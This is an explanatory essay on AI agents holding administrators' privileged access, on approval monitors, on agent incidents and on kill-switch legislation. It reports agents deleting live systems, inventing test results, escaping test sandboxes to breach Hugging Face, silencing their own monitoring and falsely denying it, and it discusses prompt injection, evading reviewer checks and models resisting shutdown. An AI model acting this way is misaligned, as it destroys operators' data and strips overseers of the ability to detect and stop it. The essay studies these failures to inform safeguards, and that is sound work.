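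When an agent takes over administrators' work, it also takes over their privileged access. Suppose a company cuts its administrators from twenty to three and gives an agent the access the other seventeen had. In the custodian calculation, the annual chance of abuse falls from 2% to 0.3%. But that calculation covers only the three remaining administrators. Anyone who can give the agent instructions can also use its access. That may include employees who never had an administrator's password, and even outsiders, who can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. The agent may also do something harmful that nobody asked for.

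### Whose account the agent uses

The easiest way to give an agent access is to run it under the account of the person who starts it. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that their company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. An agent running under an engineer's account can use any of her permissions at any moment, including those she may use only twice a year and knows when to leave alone. The log also records the agent's actions under her name, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether she or the agent deleted a file. Hospital staff in Oslo created the same problem when they borrowed one another's passwords.

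A separate account for each agent, with only the access its task needs, would reduce both problems. It would also make the agent easier to halt, because someone could close its account without locking out the engineer. NIST has asked companies and government bodies how they should identify and control agents that can reach their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.)

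Least privilege is hard to apply to an open-ended task, and an agent that sets up access for others can also grant more than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked the request.

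### When another agent gives the approval

Many agents ask a person for permission before a risky step, which resembles a two-person rule. *The Authority Gap*, a Security Management article by a threat manager in the aerospace industry, calls this safeguard a fallacy when agents work at high speed, because people can't follow what the agent is doing and tend to approve its requests on trust.

Anthropic's data support this. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have at some point turned the requests off for at least some commands. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured.

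The testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which uses a second AI model to review each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

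Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so engineers looking after a live system might do better, though the gap is very large. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, which suggests that people review more carefully when the question is bigger. It may therefore be better to ask people about a few important decisions than about every command. Security Management similarly recommends that people oversee the rules agents follow rather than each action.

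OpenAI has made the same change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an example from internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 15 seconds each, 720 approvals would take a person three hours.

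The reviewer refused about 90% of invented cases in which an agent went too far in trying to finish its task, for example by weakening security settings. But it reviews only requests to leave the restricted area, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Testers also found ways to mislead it.

An agent can also try again after a refusal. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past a check, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 69%. Anthropic's system goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row, which would reduce that chance to about 30%. OpenAI stops an agent after repeated refusals.

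Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those changes are a large part of an administrator's work, so the evidence for automated approval is weakest where an agent would replace an administrator.

### Two agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted the live database, which held business contacts. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*, he had told the agent repeatedly not to make changes, and it reportedly also invented test results. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion.

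The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had write access to the database, so the data were safe only as long as it complied. Revoking that access would have enforced the freeze.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself on the ninth day of the project, Tom's Hardware reports. By then it was too late to stop the deletion. The agent told him it couldn't be undone, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin may well have been able to repair the damage all along, but he was relying on the agent that had caused it to tell him what was possible.

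In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system that shows cloud customers their costs. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours. The system served one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder.

Amazon said that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, which they normally would. Employees described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that the earlier outage had not affected a customer-facing cloud service.

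Amazon then published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any tool or a manual change. It said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false".

The permissions made the deletion possible, as Amazon said, but the agent's judgement was also part of the cause, because the same permissions allowed many other actions and the agent chose that one. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It did not give the error rates needed to check this, which would compare similar changes made with and without AI tools.

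Both accounts lead to much the same remedy. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which puts a person back into the process. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times explains who noticed the fault or why the repair took 13 hours, so it isn't clear whether people had trouble taking over from the agent.

### OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

The most serious case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the agents weren't doing administrative work. They got out of their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

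Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents also coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems between 7 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the board, and they decide the test doesn't need to stop |
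| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an investigation and later rebuild the affected service, which clears the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents are responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
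| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that starts with very little access can therefore become a privileged insider.

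OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. They had found the message board but hadn't understood what it meant. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Formal compartments, like those proposed for secret AI research, could make such gaps in understanding more common.

Fortune (2026) reports that many of the agents attacking Hugging Face vanished during the attack, and that outside investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended the agents' tests without realising what the agents were doing. Without this luck, Hugging Face might not have been able to overcome the attack.

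According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators wanted to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models' safeguards, which are meant to stop attackers, blocked the investigators' requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to a model whose weights anyone can download, ran it on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an emergency.

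OpenAI has a system that monitors the reasoning its models write as they work, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic because it is for the current version, which OpenAI improved using what it learned from the incident.

The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule seems well suited to what went wrong in June, because staff who don't understand an alert no longer have to prove that the activity is dangerous before they stop it.

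OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. That would be faster than any person, but it works only if agents can't reach the shutdown system, and these agents had obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. Speed matters because halting an agent doesn't repair the damage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor detects a problem, and that stopping the agent won't undo it. (Two members of Congress responded to the breach with a shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.)

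### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Like the NSA's administrators, AI agents that do administrators' work can have power over the records meant for detecting their own misbehaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering jobs used that power.

In the first incident, on 3 October, someone had told an agent not to send messages while it searched a staff chat service. The agent took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received the warnings. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitor to match the code it was copying. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said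 no.

Nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). No lost data came to light in either case, but people lost the ability to find out if something went wrong.

Both cases also show a weakness in having agents check one another. In the first, a second agent had warned against silencing the alerts, but it worked for the first agent and silenced them when ordered to. An approver, whether a person or a program, isn't independent if it takes orders from whoever is asking for approval. OpenAI already required its reviewing agent for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, but it evidently didn't block these.

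OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet for why the agents did this. They may simply have been too persistent in carrying out their instructions, or they may have had some tendency to avoid being monitored, which the company plans to test for. The false denial makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, though an agent that loses track of its own changes could also give a wrong answer.

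OpenAI has given its reviewing agent specific instructions about monitoring, and plans to automatically shut down any work that isn't adequately monitored. Automatic shutdown seems more reliable than the instructions because it doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Keeping the monitor's settings where no agent's account can change them would also be more reliable, and would work regardless of the agents' motives.

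By August 2026, the research organisation METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

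### Losing the skill to take over

If an agent fails, someone has to take over its work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. But they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails, so operators have to handle the hardest situations with little practice.

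Bainbridge describes problems with both attention and skill. Even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour, which fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. Skills fade without use, people find it harder to remember knowledge they rarely need, and they may take over without knowing what state the system is in. She points out that the first generation of operators relies on skills learned before automation, which later generations won't have. A company might therefore see no problem for years after it gives its administrators' work to agents.

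Her paper argues from earlier research rather than from an experiment. Some of the best-known recent evidence about skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

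Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

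But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, and the doctors might instead have paid less attention because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. Finding a growth on a screen is also different from repairing a server, so the study is only suggestive about administrators.

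In either case, the remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't feasible, train on a simulator. Meta's and Cloudflare's recovery drills are similar. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so engineers probably also need to do some ordinary repairs themselves. A company could reserve a fixed share of repairs for people, even though an agent would be faster.

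The lost skills may not matter much if people use AI to take over from AI. Hugging Face's investigators did this successfully, but only because they found a model that was available, would process the data and was separate from the agents they were investigating. They also had to know enough to judge its results.

### When nobody is left to refuse

Administrators can refuse orders, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such refusals have been an important check on power. Someone who wants to seize control of a country needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them might refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems can do their work, a leader may no longer need their cooperation.

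To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an illegal order needs 50 people to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, that chance falls to 14%. Fifty copies of the same AI model don't restore the original protection, because they had the same training and will probably all refuse or all obey.

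Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. The AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. They might have a secret loyalty that someone built in during training, which could pass to later models if AI helps to develop them. Or a small group might have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the notes to an interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. This figure is best read as a considered guess, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

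The argument also applies to smaller abuses. A chief executive who wants to read a rival's messages or hide a failed safety test might have to ask an administrator, who could refuse. The NSA's critics had a similar worry in 2013, but automation couldn't do most of an administrator's work at the time.

#### AI staff that refuse illegal orders

One proposed remedy is to build the refusal into the AI. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested building systems that follow the law and company rules, even if the head of the company wants otherwise, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to protect models from tampering, check them for secret loyalties and share access to powerful capabilities more widely.

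AI agents in these roles might be a better check than people. Employees often carry out orders they know are wrong because they fear for their jobs, but an agent has no salary to lose. Criminals also couldn't coerce an agent by threatening its family, as the Northern Bank thieves did with two managers.

But whoever controls an agent's training can change what it refuses to do. The head of a company might order a new version that obeys, and the agent could do little to stop it. A two-person rule for changes to the model would help only if the second person were independent of the leader. Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, but they couldn't count on finding them in the model's weights.

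Reports from agents would also include mistakes. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and wrongly report one in 100,000. The people receiving the reports would get ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. If there were one real abuse a year, they would have to pick it out from among those false alarms, and they would need time and access to investigate. Agents that watch for misconduct would also be watching ordinary employees.

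An agent that can refuse its managers may also be harder to control when its own judgement is wrong. It might refuse a legitimate repair because it mistakes the engineer for a saboteur. Developers could reduce this risk by training it to decline tasks without resisting people who try to stop or replace it, just as a human administrator can refuse an order but still hand over access to the system. People could then still halt and correct the agent, but a leader determined to misuse it could replace it with one that obeys.

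## Laws that require a way to stop AI systems

Training an agent to accept being stopped is useful only if someone has kept a working way to stop it. No US federal law requires AI companies to keep one, though Congress is considering such a requirement. The European Union has passed broader rules but recently postponed them, and California makes large developers publish their plans. A stop mechanism also needs people who have permission to use it and will respond when called, and the laws differ a good deal in how much they require companies to ensure this.

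### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most direct proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would apply to companies that run an AI system and offer it to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

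A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
- cut off users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government considers a risk
- shut the system down.

These are all ways of halting a system. The bill doesn't require the ability to inspect or correct one, but it tells the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider milder measures when it writes the detailed rules. DHS could require companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

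A model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading of the revenue condition, the bill wouldn't apply to any new model until the following January, when the company may be about to replace it. The bill has DHS update the definitions every year, so DHS could avoid this by treating successive models as one technology. The cost condition could also exclude models over time. If cloud prices halved, a model that took $150 million of computing power to develop would count as a $75 million model and no longer be covered.

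A company that broke the rules would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the lower penalty could exceed that revenue. But a company earning $30 billion a year from its system takes in about $82 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to shut the system down. DHS could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

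Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive in January, because otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened.

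A similar bill has already failed once in the Senate. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act without debate, which requires every senator's consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill, objecting that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day without hearing from the people who work in it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’ as Senate* (2026).

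### When the government could order a shutdown

Under Lieu's bill, DHS could order any of the four actions once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The examples below are invented.

| Covered incident | Example |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | An engineer secretly restarts a model after an order to stop it |
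| Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage | A model that helps to run a power grid causes a long blackout |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | A model does badly on purpose when a monitor checks its hacking skills |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent removes its own safety restrictions to finish a task |

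The sabotage clause doesn't specify who commits the sabotage, so it would cover a human insider as well as the AI system. This is the closest the bill comes to addressing insider threats from staff.

Loss of control is the broadest category, because it doesn't require harm. The bill lists subverting a monitoring mechanism as an example, so both cases would seem to qualify if the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in October 2026 ran on a model the company also sells. DHS would have to keep its response proportionate, which in a case like this might mean suspending a few accounts.

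The bill might not cover the breach that prompted much of the interest in it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. Broadband Breakfast adds that the agents used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Yet Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, presents the bill as a response to that breach.

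The mismatch is probably due to timing, since the text Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. A lawyer could still argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that argument wouldn't help with an unreleased model. An amendment could settle both points by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test.

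### A capability without named people

The bill would require a technical capability, but it does not specify who may use it, how many people must be able to use it, or whether they must practise. A company could comply by giving a single engineer the power to shut down its model, or by giving that power to eight people, any of whom can act alone. Under the custodian calculation's assumptions, nobody would be available in 40% of emergencies with the single engineer, compared with fewer than one in a thousand with the eight people.

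The bill would also do little to reveal a switch that doesn't work. DHS would have to verify, by audit or inspection, that a company had carried out an emergency order, but it wouldn't have to check the switch beforehand. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could find out during an emergency that its switch was broken, repair it three weeks later and owe no penalty.

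Some leniency is sensible because, without it, companies would have reason to hide defects they find in their own drills. But a company that never holds a drill gets the same protection. It would be better to offer the 30 days only to companies that regularly test their switch.

DHS could fill some of these gaps. The bill gives it 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could recommend a minimum number of people on call and a yearly drill. But the binding rules are due after only 90 days, so companies might build their mechanisms before the standards are published.

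### The European Union's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has more requirements about people. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. These requirements cover inspecting, halting and at least some correcting, though a loan officer who can reverse a decision can't repair the model that made it.

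Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose no such duty. A company would have to be able to stop its system, but would have to do so only if DHS ordered it to.

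Article 14 also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Awareness may not help much, judging by Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition cameras, the Act requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The two-person rule applies to relying on the system, not to stopping it, which seems right.

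Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, output or performance. A dishonest loan officer at the bank is authorised and isn't a third party, so the article doesn't clearly protect against insiders. The Act also doesn't specify how many overseers the bank needs or whether one must be on duty whenever the system is running.

Companies don't have to follow these articles yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the bank's and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay applies to deployers as well as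 providers and gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Those standards could define "authority" and "support" more specifically.

The high-risk rules depend on how an organisation uses a system, so they would probably not cover a frontier model that does research inside the company that built it. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine a provider that refuses. These rules have no equivalent to Article 26's requirement for a competent person with authority to intervene.

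### California's published plans and the White House accord

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and to describe in advance when they would do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or alteration by insiders or outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around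 oversight.

The law therefore requires companies to address security and intervention in the same document, but not to explain how each affects the other. A company could write that two custodians must approve every operation on the weights, and elsewhere that staff will quickly contain a dangerous model, without saying whether containment requires the custodians' approval. Because the document is published, outsiders can at least notice the omission and ask about it.

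Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, much less than the daily penalties in Lieu's bill.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who looks after the servers might not qualify, even though a manager might well need that engineer's help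 to hide a failed safety test. A contractor, as Edward Snowden was, wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they believe to be illegal conduct.

Congress may override parts of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, a November outline from one of the bill's sponsors would instead keep state laws that protect people more than federal law does, but no bill text has followed.

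The federal government has meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

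In accounting, internal controls are measures such as requiring one employee to request a payment and another to approve it. Standards modeled on these controls would probably be good at limiting what one insider can do, but they might not specify who can stop a model at night. Even if the standards are vague, auditors could still check this by asking a company who is on call that evening, then watching that person shut down a test copy of the model.

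### How electric utilities relax their access rules

None of these AI laws deals with what should happen when a security rule keeps out someone who is needed in an emergency. The US rules for hospital records require a way to get essential information in an emergency, but they leave the method to each hospital. The electricity industry has worked out a more detailed answer.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards, known as CIP, for the computers that control the high-voltage grid. The standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. A person must normally complete security training and get the utility's authorisation before they can access its more important control systems. Visitors to protected areas need a constant escort, and the utility must log their visits.

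Some of these requirements contain an exception for a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". NERC defines this as a situation that affects safety or grid reliability and involves conditions such as a risk of injury or death, a natural disaster, civil unrest, an equipment failure, a cyberattack that requires emergency help, or a large-scale staff shortage. For example, if an ice storm damages a control centre and most of its technicians can't get to work, the utility can declare an exceptional circumstance and let a technician from a neighbouring company work on the equipment that day without the usual training or an escort.

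The exception suspends only the requirements that mention it, and each utility must have a policy for declaring an exception and responding to it. It doesn't suspend the rule that a utility must remove a dismissed employee's remote and unescorted access within 24 hours. This is sensible because a resentful former employee is no less dangerous during a storm. NERC also requires utilities to test their plans for recovering these systems at least every 15 months, so the people who use the exception should have had some practice.

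The exception has weaknesses too. The utility decides when an exceptional circumstance exists, and "equipment failure" could cover a lot of ordinary trouble. An insider could loosen the rules by causing a failure. The exception also covers the visitor log, which an investigator would want afterwards. By contrast, hospitals that use emergency access drop the need for permission but keep the log.

An AI company could adapt the idea by letting an outside expert examine a misbehaving model during an emergency without the usual training, advance approval or clearance. Unlike those rules, the limit on how much data can leave the building would stay in force, because stolen weights can't be recovered, whereas a damaged control system can usually be repaired. The expert could still make mistakes or even sabotage the work, but couldn't steal the model.

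### When the off switch is the target

Any mechanism that stops a system also gives insiders and people with stolen credentials a way to cause an outage. In *AI is already too powerful*, an opinion article defending his bill, Lieu (2026) compares its shutdown mechanism to the kill switches on subways and jet skis, and to the feature that lets people erase a stolen iPhone remotely. In 2012, however, hackers took over the journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and used that feature to erase his phone, tablet and laptop, as he recounted in Wired. Shutting down a frontier model could also affect far more people than stopping a jet ski, because the model may serve millions at once.

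AI companies can already turn off their own services, so attackers could target that ability even without a law. A legal duty to keep the mechanism working adds only a little to that risk. Companies can reduce the risk by requiring more approvals for larger stops. One person might be able to suspend an account or slow a model down, while shutting down a service that hospitals depend on would take two. Lieu's bill would allow this arrangement and would require DHS to consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

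The bill would give attackers one new route, impersonating the government. DHS would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, rather than having a switch of its own. The staff could check that the order is genuine before acting on it, but the bill doesn't provide a way to do so, and the threat of a $20 million daily penalty would discourage a long delay. DHS and the companies could agree on a verification procedure in advance.

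#### Misuse by the government

A government could also use a genuine order for a bad purpose, such as punishing a company that had criticised it. Loss of control covers so much that officials could probably find an incident to cite. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have another five days to decide, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a wrongful shutdown might last a week before DHS reached its deadline. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, which might deter some abuse.

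Lieu replies that the government already shuts down AI models, with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models after researchers at Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise because the law gave them no graduated options.

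The June case shows the value of being able to stop part of a service, because Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply with a narrower order. But Lieu's bill wouldn't remove the government's power to use export controls, so a government that wanted to avoid the bill's appeals and reports could still use them as it did in June.

According to *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026), Kennedy's bill avoids this problem by letting the companies decide whether to use the switch. That protects them from a vindictive official but relies on managers to turn off their own main source of income. A compromise might let DHS order a short pause on its own authority and require a judge's approval to extend it.

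#### Systems that resist being stopped

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate about kill switches is misplaced because AI systems can't yet seize computers and prevent people from shutting them down. Giella reports that he would rather require companies to monitor their systems. The July breach partly supports him, because OpenAI could still stop its agents by ending the tests but didn't understand what they were doing. But companies that monitor their systems still need a way to stop them, because someone has to act on the alert.

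Others doubt that a switch would work against a capable model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have seen them try all three. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

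The remedy for that trick is out-of-band access. Staff can stop a model without the servers' passwords by cutting the power to the data centre, provided the power controls aren't on a network that the model can reach. Lieu's bill doesn't require the off switch to be out of the model's reach, so a company could comply with a switch that the model could disable.

Copying is harder to deal with, because the company's switch can't shut down a copy on someone else's machines. Lieu's bill would require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order so that investigators could study them, but it doesn't require the company to protect them from theft.
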